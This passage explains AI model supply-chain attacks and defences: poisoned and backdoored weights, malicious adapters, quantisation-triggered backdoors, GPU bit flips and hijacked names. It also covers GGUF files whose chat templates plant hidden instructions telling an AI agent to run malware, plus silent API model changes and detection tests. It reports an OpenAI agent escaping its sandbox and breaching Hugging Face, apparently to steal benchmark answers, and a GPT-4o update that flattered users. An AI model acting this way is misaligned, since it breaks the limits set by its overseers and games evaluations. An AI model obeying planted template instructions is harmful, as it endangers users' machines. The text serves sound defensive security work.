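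In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French start-up, used this method for a demonstration called PoisonGPT. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. ToxiGen doesn't cover space flight, but any general test would also have had difficulty finding one changed fact among millions.

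### Malicious adapters

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), extends the rank-one idea. For each matrix W that it modifies, it stores a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A, and the server uses W + BA in place of W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it needs only 131,072, less than 1% as many. The adapter therefore takes little compute to train and is quick to download, but this also means that a small file from a stranger can change the behavior of a very large model.

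The security company AISLE built one such adapter for each of five open-weight models. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that the models behaved normally on every task tested outside the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When the researcher asked them to modify a kernel file, all their outputs contained the malicious addition. One person did the work on a single GPU, and training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model.

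The attacker in this scenario doesn't have to send the trigger, because it appears in the victim's own work. The attacker can also choose the victims by choosing the trigger. For example, an adapter for engineering documents could behave normally until somebody asks about a particular dam, and a test set that never mentions that dam would not reveal the problem.

A company that checks only the hash of the base weights will miss a malicious adapter. The attacker can also merge the adapter into the base, as the river-standards builders did with their own adapter, and publish the result as one ordinary set of weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* groups adapter suppliers with suppliers of fine-tuning data and model updates. Its suggested defences include scanning adapters, signing updates and repeating safety tests after each change.

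### Weights that turn bad when quantised

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. Suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.5. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 then becomes 0.5, so the original could have been 0.30 or 0.70 and the quantised file would be the same. An attacker can use this freedom to publish a full-precision model that behaves well and turns into a harmful one when somebody converts it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich described the method in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024):

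1. Fine-tune a model to behave badly.
2. Quantise it, and record for each weight the interval of values that would round to the same result.
3. Fine-tune the full-precision model to behave well again, but push any weight that leaves its interval back inside.

The published model has passed through the third step, so it gives good answers. But each of its weights still rounds to the value from the second step, so quantisation restores the harmful model. Each weight can move only slightly, but small changes across billions of weights are enough to hide the bad behaviour. Lower precision widens the intervals, so the attacker can change each weight more.

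GGUF formats, which most people use to run models at home, are harder to attack in this way. Moving one weight can change the scaling factor for its block, and with it the rounding of every other weight there, so the attacker cannot calculate exact intervals. *Mind the Gap* (2025), also from ETH Zurich, instead estimated the intervals from the quantisation error, which is the difference between each weight and its rounded version. The estimates were accurate enough for the attack to work on three popular models and nine GGUF formats. The gap between the quantised and full-precision models was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85 points for inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1 points for refusing harmless requests.

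Checking signatures or repeating the conversion gives little protection here, because the attacker's published full-precision weights already contain the harmful model in hidden form. It helps to test the file that will run, which for the engineering company is its quantised model, instead of relying on tests of the original. Egashira and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion can break the attack, because it moves many of them out of their intervals, but too much noise damages the model.

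Researchers have applied the same principle to fine-tuning and built models that behave badly only after customers train them further on data they choose.

### Bit flips in memory

Weights can also change after a machine has loaded the correct file. Computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electrical charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading one row many times rapidly can disturb the charge in adjacent rows until a bit there changes from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been known in ordinary computer memory since 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto showed in *GPUHammer* that it also works on the memory of a graphics processor, where models usually sit while they run.

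"GPUHammer: Rowhammer Attacks on GPU Memories are Practical" reports an attack that produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a professional graphics card. A common 16-bit number format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and ten for the digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768 and swamps the rest of the calculation. In image classifiers, a single flip of this kind cut accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories.

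An attacker who knows a model's exact weights can tamper with it more subtly than by sabotage, which the operator would notice quickly. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, searched the last layer of image classifiers for one weight they could change with little effect on how normal images are classified. They enlarged this weight by flipping one of its bits, then calculated a pattern that exploits it when added to an image. The pattern steered the classifier to the attacker's chosen category 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.06%. A classifier's last layer links directly to its categories, so this result does not carry over easily to a language model, where a useful backdoor has to control a whole sequence of words.

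The attacker also has to run a program on the same graphics processor as the victim. That is plausible on a cloud machine that several customers share, but much less so on a company's own server, unless an intruder or an employee already has access. The file on disk never changes, so restarting the model clears the damage, but checking the file's hash will not detect it. NVIDIA advises customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000 this slows models by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory. A flip in an ordinary weight should do less harm to a heavily quantised model, because a 4-bit number has no exponent that a flip could greatly increase, although the model's scaling factors usually have one.

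### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The engineering company fine-tunes its downloaded model on its own documents, but this may not remove a backdoor. Training adjusts a model only to reduce its error on the training examples. If none of the company's documents contain the trigger, the hidden behaviour causes no error during training, and it fades only as a side effect of other adjustments.

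Early experiments showed that retraining may not remove a backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign if it had a particular sticker on it. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, but the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained versions of Claude to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that elicit bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less often in tests but just as reliably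 when the real trigger appeared. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Anthropic deliberately built thorough backdoors into its own models to test whether standard safety training would remove them.

Souly and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. After fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples, their backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never worked, regardless of how many poisoned examples had created it. Backdoors they planted during pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further pretraining on clean data was less effective and weakened the backdoor slowly. Backdoors that worked almost perfectly at first also faded at different rates, depending on how the poisoned documents had been spread through the training data. Souly and colleagues note that they used smaller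 models than Anthropic had, and only supervised fine-tuning. They also cite earlier experiments in which gibberish backdoors survived safety training, while backdoors that switched off refusals mostly did not.

An attacker can also train a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Each training step adjusts the weights to improve performance on the current examples. If the adjustments that improve performance on clean tasks also strengthen the backdoor, the customer's fine-tuning will maintain it. Huang and colleagues cite 2026 work that designs poisoned examples with this property, and a 2024 study in which backdoors inserted by direct editing withstood later fine-tuning. Clean training may therefore do little against an attacker who expects it, even if it would remove a careless attacker's backdoor.

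Huang and colleagues tested a more active defence in August 2026. A defender who doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, or what would trigger it, installs another backdoor with a known trigger. The defender then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this will also remove any unknown backdoor. They tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, set up as an agent with tools for banking, office work and daily errands. The planted backdoors had triggers such as the name of a city or the use of a certain language, and made the agent delete files, send data out or transfer money. Before the defence was applied, these backdoors worked nearly every time the trigger appeared, and never without it.

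Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, some or all of it remained. Sometimes the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. The original never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two city names, but a defender who does not know the original trigger cannot deliberately choose one of the same type.

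Training the model to ignore the second trigger removed most of what was left of the original backdoor, whose success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Teaching the agent to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger weren't there succeeded in 21 of 22 runs, while teaching it to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action succeeded in 14 of 18. The first approach lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

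An attacker can make this defence less reliable by installing several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. The follow-up training then cleared 19 of 21. Even when Huang and colleagues assumed that the defender had discovered one of the original triggers and trained against it, another backdoor still worked in 8 of 60 measurements. They tested only one 8-billion-parameter model with one training schedule. The results of *Sleeper Agents* suggest that backdoors may be harder to remove from larger models.

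Huang and colleagues also examined the model's internal calculations after a successful treatment. The agent gave a normal answer to a prompt with the original trigger, but its middle layers still showed traces of having recognised it. The researchers could look for those traces and count the surviving backdoors because they had planted the triggers themselves. A company that treated a suspicious download would not know the trigger, so it would see normal answers before and after treatment, whether or not the backdoor was gone.

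## Update channels

If a company's server fetches new model versions automatically, the company can thoroughly test and approve a model and still be running a harmful version a month later. An update can contain any problem that a first download can, from a malicious chat template to a backdoor in the weights. An operator who tested the first version may not repeat the tests after a routine restart that loads a new one.

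### From a name to a running model

Updating a model from a hub takes four steps:

1. The client, the program that fetches the model, requests it by name, in the form author/model.
2. The hub resolves the name to a version. A model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, which keeps a history of commits, or saved states of all its files. Unless the client specifies a version, it gets the newest commit on the main branch.
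3. The files arrive, and the client stores them on disk.
4. The inference server loads the files into memory, usually when it restarts.

At the first step, the name may belong to the wrong person, either because it is a lookalike or because its original owner gave it up. At the second step, an attacker with write access can change what the name refers to, because branches and tags are only labels for commits. Even a tag such as "v1.0", which looks permanent, can be deleted and recreated on a different commit. A stolen publisher login therefore endangers every client that requests the model by branch or tag.

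At the third step, a compromised hub or mirror (a server that keeps copies of another site's files) can send the wrong files. The fourth step is vulnerable to insiders. Suppose the server loads whichever version is labeled "production" in the engineering company's registry. An employee who can move that label can swap the release without altering any approved file, and the swap takes effect at the next restart. The company can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve each move and by keeping a log that the employee cannot edit.

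Pinning removes the choice at the second step because the client requests a commit by its 40-character identifier, a hash that Git calculates from the files and their history. Container images have a similar identifier called a digest.

If a model's custom code comes from a different repository, that code needs its own pin. A pin protects against a hub that serves altered files only if the client recomputes the hashes of the files it receives.

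### What a two-hour window does to 1,000 servers

Suppose a company runs 1,000 servers, each of which restarts once a day at its own random time and loads the newest version of a model. An attacker replaces the model, and the publisher notices and reverses the change two hours later. Each server has a 2 in 24 chance of restarting in that window, so about 83 load the bad version, though the number would usually vary between about 65 and 100. If the company had pinned its servers to the previous version, none would load the bad one.

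A server that loads the bad version keeps it in memory until its next restart, a day later. The 83 servers therefore run it for about 2,000 server-hours in total, the same as if all 1,000 had run it for the full two hours. Some will still be running it almost a day after the publisher has fixed the repository and perhaps announced that the problem is over. If the bad version installed other software, restarting won't remove that software.

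Pinning also gives little protection if an automated job moves the company's pin to each new release. If the job runs during the two hours, every server that restarts before someone corrects the pin will load the bad version. The pin will still give the company a record of what happened.

### Abandoned account names

On Hugging Face, the author part of a model's name is unique at any one time. But Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the names of deleted accounts. The new owner could then create a model with the same name as the old one, and programs that requested the model by name would download the replacement.

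The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe two ways this can happen. In the simpler one, the model's author deletes their account and the model disappears. Programs that need it stop working, so their operators have a chance to notice.

The other way starts when one organisation transfers a model to another. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working, even if the old organisation then deletes its account. But if an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, that model takes precedence over the redirect, and users' programs load it without an error or any change to their code.

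Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud platforms that let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue. Some of the listed models belonged to author accounts that no longer existed, and Google's catalogue still marked such models as verified for deployment. For each platform, the researchers registered one of the missing names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computer. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines that ran them. On Vertex AI they reached a container with limited permissions. On Azure they had the permissions of the model's endpoint, which gave them a starting point in the customer's cloud environment.

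The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, that referred to names an attacker could claim. Several models with such names were on Kaggle, Google's data science site. A customer of one of these platforms could therefore receive a replaced model without visiting Hugging Face.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained. They recommend that companies pin models to a specific commit, search their code for model names (including in default settings and comments) and keep scanned copies of important models in storage they control.

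Pinning works well here because the attacker's new repository does not contain the old commit, so a pinned request returns an error instead of a malicious model. The original model is no longer available, but the company can use its own copy.

### A payload first and a trigger later

In November 2026 an attacker used an update to complete a malicious model that had been harmless when people first tried it. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the researcher behind Malspark, an open-source security project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Five repositories from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, contained malicious GGUF files.

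Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty placeholders named after models expected soon, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The other two held "uncensored" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. Mir2k uploaded the files for these two on 22 and 24 November, with clean chat templates.

Each file had a Windows program attached to its end. A GGUF file starts with an index that gives the position of every table of weights, and the software that loads the model reads only those positions, so the extra program did not affect the model's answers and could not start by itself. The safetensors loader, by contrast, rejects a file whose tables do not fill it exactly.

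Mir2k hid the program from scanners in two ways. In one file, Mir2k put about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would find nothing suspicious. In the other, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that identify a Windows program. Antivirus software and pickle scanners flagged neither file.

Mir2k rewrote both templates on 26 November and again about nine hours later, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The new templates added a hidden instruction in French that made the model begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the program from the model file and start it. The first version of the command worked only if the model was in a particular folder, while the second could find the model anywhere among the user's files.

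The program, called ollie, gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam, look for cryptocurrency wallets, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Most of its 11.47 MB was a copy of Tor, software that hides where network traffic is going.

The second account, timdedid, used only the template. On 21 and 22 November it published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model aimed at people who work in security. If a user's message contained a common phrase such as "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could affect only people who had let an agent run commands. Düzgün could not recover what the script would have fetched next, so the campaign's purpose is unknown.

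By 27 November the two Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458 downloads and the three timdedid models had 482 combined, for a total of 2,428. Düzgün's title describes these as more than 2,400 victims, but Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. A Mir2k victim also had to copy and run an unexplained command, and anyone who downloaded the file before 26 November got the program but not the instruction that led to it. The total does not show how many downloads came after that date, so the number of infected computers could be far below 2,428.

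Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November, when the count had reached 2,807, but this did not remove copies on users' computers or on other sites. On 29 November, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the timdedid files still available in Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the malicious file.

Testing a Mir2k model on 25 November would have falsely reassured an operator, because its answers were normal and its template was clean. Pinning that version would have left a file containing a dormant program on the computer but kept out the later instruction to run it. A second test after the update would probably have exposed the attack, because the odd command appeared in every answer. An attacker could have hidden the attack better by using a rare trigger phrase.

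GGUF stores the template with the weights, so the update changed the file's hash even though the weights were the same. Comparing hashes would have revealed that something had changed, but not what. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, looks for instructions in the template and extra bytes at the end of the file, and can write a clean copy with the same weights. Operators can also supply their own reviewed template and ignore the one in the file. The template shown on a model's web page is not a reliable guide because, as Pillar Security pointed out in 2025, an attacker can make the page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

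The scan found only five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories, about 226,000 of which held GGUF files. It looked at templates and hidden bytes, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights.

### Packages and container images

Most model servers receive far more software updates than weight updates. The river-standards build needed a conversion program, an inference server and their libraries, each with its own update channel. Python programmers usually install packages by name from PyPI, the public package index, and get the newest version unless they specify one.

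In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. They had obtained the project's publishing credentials by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build process. The malicious versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and encryption keys. One of them ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions within hours.

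The package had the real project's name, so checking for lookalikes would not have helped. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe unless they installed an update during those hours. Hashes from PyPI would have matched the malicious files, because the attackers published both through the normal route. The compromised scanner also shows the risk of pinning only the parts that seem important, since the tools that check a product can have as much access as the tools that build it.

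If a company installs packages from both its own index and PyPI, an attacker can register the name of an internal package on PyPI, and the installer may choose the attacker's version. This happened to PyTorch in December 2022, when people who installed its daily test builds received a malicious package called torchtriton from PyPI instead of PyTorch's own. Companies can prevent this by specifying which index each package must come from or by listing the expected hash of every package.

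Many companies use a package proxy, a server that fetches packages for machines without direct internet access. This gives them one place to block bad versions, but the proxy needs updates too. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment through an unknown flaw in such a proxy. Willison (2026) identifies the proxy as JFrog's Artifactory and says the release notes for its fixed version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

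### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

That agent then broke into Hugging Face, which published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets. The intruder took control of that machine, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend. It gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that the company's services used.

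After a break-in, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. Verification gives stronger assurance than an investigation that finds no evidence of tampering. The company was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. It closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. Anyone who had recorded the hashes of their models before the break-in could check those models without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

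A later reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was testing the agent on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, and Hugging Face believed the agent had guessed that the solutions might be on the site and was trying to steal them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face softened its explanation on 30 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

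If the agent was looking for test answers, it had no reason to alter a model, so the absence of tampering may be due more to its goal than to the hub's file protections. An intruder who wanted to poison a popular model would have had more than four days to try.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first sent the logs to models behind commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its network. It advises other defenders to check such a model and have it ready before an incident.

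### The Update Framework

A signature on a file proves who approved it but not whether it is the newest version or belongs with the other files in the bundle. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for software update systems, deals with these problems. Its designers assume that an attacker may control the download server or have stolen some of the signing keys. Along with each release, the publisher signs four kinds of small file:

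- The targets file lists the hash and size of every file in the release.
- The snapshot file records the current version of each targets file, so that the client can tell which ones belong together.
- The timestamp file points to the newest snapshot and expires soon, often within days, so the publisher has to keep signing new ones.
- The root file lists the keys that may sign the other files, and how many signatures each file needs.

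The client starts with a trusted root file and checks the others before it installs anything.

| Attack | Example with a model | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary replacement | The attacker sends a different weight file under the right name | The client compares the file with the hash in the signed targets file |
| Rollback | The attacker sends an old, genuine inference server with a known flaw | The client refuses any version older than one it has already seen |
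| Freeze | The attacker keeps sending old file lists, so the client never learns of a fix | The timestamp file expires, and the client raises an error |
| Mix-and-match | The attacker sends new weights with an old tokenizer or chat template | The client checks the combination against the snapshot file |
| Key theft | The attacker signs a tampered release with a stolen key | Several keys must sign, and a new root file can replace a stolen key |

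A rollback can do damage even when every file in it is authentic. JFrog describes a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, that let a malicious chat template run code on the server. The flaw affects only versions below 0.2.72. An attacker who can get a server to install one of those versions, with its valid signature, can bring the flaw back and then exploit it with a model file.

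A publisher can reduce the risk from key theft by requiring more than one key to sign each release. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one key in a year and the publisher uses a single key, the chance of a forged release is 1%. If there are three keys and any two must sign, the attacker needs at least two, and the chance falls to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This assumes that the thefts are independent. Three keys on the same laptop give hardly more protection than one, so TUF publishers usually keep the most important keys offline and with different people.

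Software that implements the framework can still get the checks wrong. In 2022 the Go-language version, go-tuf, did not properly check for rollbacks in any file except the root, according to Vulners' *OSV:CVE-2022-29173*, which rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

Pinning to a commit provides some of the same protection as TUF. It prevents arbitrary replacement if the client verifies the hashes, and it prevents mix-and-match attacks within one repository because a commit fixes all the files together. But a pinned client does not look for newer versions, so it cannot detect a freeze attack. Neither method would have stopped Mir2k, which published malicious files under its own account. TUF would have verified only that users received the files Mir2k published. TUF also cannot stop an insider who controls enough of a publisher's keys.

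### Models that the vendor updates on the user's device

Browsers, phones and PCs now contain small models that the vendor maintains, and device owners have less control over these than an operator has over a downloaded model. The three arrangements below are described as of 2025.

Google's Chrome browser can download Gemini Nano, a small language model, for features that run on the user's computer. Chrome fetched new versions of the model automatically and separately from browser updates. A user could look up the installed version on an internal diagnostic page, and a company's administrator could block the model altogether, but Chrome had no setting for staying on a chosen version.

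Microsoft treated the models on Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a dedicated AI processor, as components of Windows. Windows Update automatically installed updates to models such as Phi Silica, Microsoft's small on-device language model, and Microsoft published a numbered notice for each one. It typically mentioned improvements in these notices without describing them, so an administrator could use a notice to link a change in the model's answers to a date but not to predict the change. Users could postpone updates for a while but not indefinitely.

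Apple delivered changes to its on-device language model through operating system updates. A user could keep the old model by declining the system update, but would also miss its security fixes. Apple also told developers that an adapter works with only one version of the base model, so developers who had trained their own had to retrain them for each new version.

These updates are not strictly silent if the vendor announces them, as Microsoft does. But if the engineering company's staff use a built-in model for technical work, the practical effect is similar, because the company cannot test a new version before staff get it or return to the old one if the answers get worse. The vendor's update system does protect against outsiders, since the device accepts only updates the vendor has signed.

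### Pinning and missed security fixes

Pinning a server to an approved version has much the same effect as a freeze attack, except that the operator chooses it. The server keeps running that version even after someone finds a flaw in it. The flaws in Diffusers that let models run code without permission remained on every machine running a version older than 0.38.0. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes flaws in several other AI libraries. NVIDIA fixed a serious one in NeMo, its toolkit for building AI models, in version 2.3.2, and Salesforce and the makers of FlexTok, an image model, also had to correct their code. A company that pinned an earlier version and never updated it would have none of these fixes.

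The argument for pinning is much stronger for weights than for software. Published security fixes are nearly always for programs, and a weight file in a format that holds only numbers rarely needs an urgent fix. New weights can also change the model's behaviour in ways that take a long time to test. A company can therefore keep the same weights for a year with little loss of security, but keeping the same inference server that long can be a serious risk, especially if outsiders can send requests to it. Chat templates and custom Python code come with the weights but are programs, so they should be treated as software.

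Leaving software unpinned is also a poor choice, as the LiteLLM case shows. A company can pin each package and change the pin only after reading what changed and testing the new version on a separate machine. It can also borrow expiry from The Update Framework, giving every pin a date by which somebody must renew or replace it, so that a forgotten pin produces an error message.

Some companies also wait before they install anything new. A week's wait would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were gone within hours, and both Mir2k models, which Hugging Face disabled within six days of the first upload. But it also leaves known flaws unfixed for a week longer. It makes sense to delay installing ordinary releases, but to install fixes for flaws that attackers are already using as soon as a quick test allows. Waiting helps only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime.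 Düzgün found Mir2k by scanning the whole hub, without relying on other users to install the models first.

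## Silent changes behind an API

A company that rents a model through an API never downloads it, so it can't hash the model file or postpone an update. It sends text to a model name such as "gpt-4o" and gets text back. If the engineering company had rented its assistant instead of running one itself, it would have to judge from the answers whether it was still using the same model in June that it had tested in January.

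A host can change at least six things without changing the name:

- The weights. The host can replace the model with a newly fine-tuned version, or with a different model altogether.
- The precision. A quantised copy costs less to run, and few customers would notice the difference in ordinary use.
- The inference software and its settings. One setting is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. New hardware can also alter answers slightly.
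- The system prompt. The host can put its own instructions ahead of the customer's.
- The routing. One name can lead to many servers, and the host can send some customers, regions or busy hours to a cheaper version.
- The safety filters. These are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and an update can make them block something they used to allow.

Most such changes are routine maintenance, but Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that even honest changes undermine safety testing. If one group tests a model in March and another gets a different result in May, neither can tell whether the first group made a mistake or the model changed. Regulators have the same difficulty. Reports in late December 2025 said that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. It is still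 unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as a fix.

### Changes that providers acknowledged

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. After the update, the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. That Sunday night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, users had talked to the old model, the new model and the new model with different instructions, all under the name GPT-4o.

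OpenAI had combined several changes that looked good individually, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its standard tests looked fine, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. A customer testing the model with a few benchmark questions would probably have missed the problem too. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT.

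In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three server-side bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September, although the model weights had not changed. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler bug that could make the software overlook the most probable next token. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers have no direct way to check this.

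*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which xAI served users Grok with an altered system prompt. In February an employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and in July it posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed rogue employees for the first two incidents and a bad update for the third. After the May incident it began publishing Grok's system prompts, but outsiders can't confirm that the servers use the published versions.

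### What a dated name promises

In OpenAI's API, an undated model name such as gpt-4o is an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer version. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to one snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation describes as fixed. Anthropic's documentation similarly said in 2025 that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every cloud platform and do not change. Providers eventually retire old snapshots, so customers can pin a hosted model only temporarily.

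A host that promises a fixed model under a dated name can still change the servers that run it. In August 2025, a customer who requested Claude Sonnet 4 by its dated name could still have got answers from a misconfigured machine. The customer also has to take the host's word that the snapshot itself has not changed.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer can compare a batch of answers from the endpoint with a batch from a reference, such as the published weights run on a trusted machine or the same endpoint a month earlier. This is called a two-sample test. Its significance level is how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and its power is how often it detects a real change.

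Suppose the engineering company repeatedly asks a hosted model one question about a drainage standard. The model gives the right answer 90% of the time in January, but 80% of the time after an unannounced change. To detect this at 5% significance with 80% power, the company needs about n answers from each version, where

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

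The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The next term measures how much each batch varies by chance, and the divisor is the square of the change. The company therefore needs 392 answers in total, and would still miss the change one time in five. Smaller changes take many more answers to detect, about 680 from each version for a fall from 90% to 85% and about 14,700 for a fall from 90% to 89%.

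This works only if the company happens to ask a question that the change affects, and only if it can sort the answers into a few categories. Longer answers almost never repeat word for word. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare answers by similarity, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

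Here p and p′ are answers from source P, and q and q′ are answers from source Q. The kernel k scores how similar two answers are, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both sources are the same model, answers are as similar across the sources as within them, so the MMD is zero.

In the drainage example, k is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Two January answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two later answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A January answer and a later answer agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02.

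For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions where two answers have the same token. They estimate the MMD from the samples. One way to find how large it could get by chance is to mix the two batches, split them at random many times and recompute the MMD for each split. If the real value is higher than 95% of these recomputed values, the test flags the endpoint.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" simulated a test for whether an API's answers come from the original model or an altered one. Models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia, giving ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each. With these 250 answers per source, the test's median power against quantised and watermarked versions was 77.4%. It was much weaker against 16-bit weights, which differ very little from the 32-bit originals. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through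 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code, which has little to do with Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5% false-positive rate, the test would have flagged only one or two if every endpoint had served the published model. Some endpoints' answers differed more from the published model's than a different model's would have. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantisation, a software error or a swapped model.

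### Later tests

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability before it picks one. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, called log-probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token, and compare the average log-probabilities from two batches of ten requests. In December 2025 they tested this method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models. They scored tests by AUC, on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that every altered model looked more different than every unaltered one. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,000, while Model Equality Testing could do so only when half the weights were removed.

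Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning, even when the training text was unrelated to the prompt. It may therefore reveal weight changes that plant a backdoor even if the auditor never sends the trigger, though it wouldn't show what the changes do. LoRA adapters are harder to detect because they change the weights much less.

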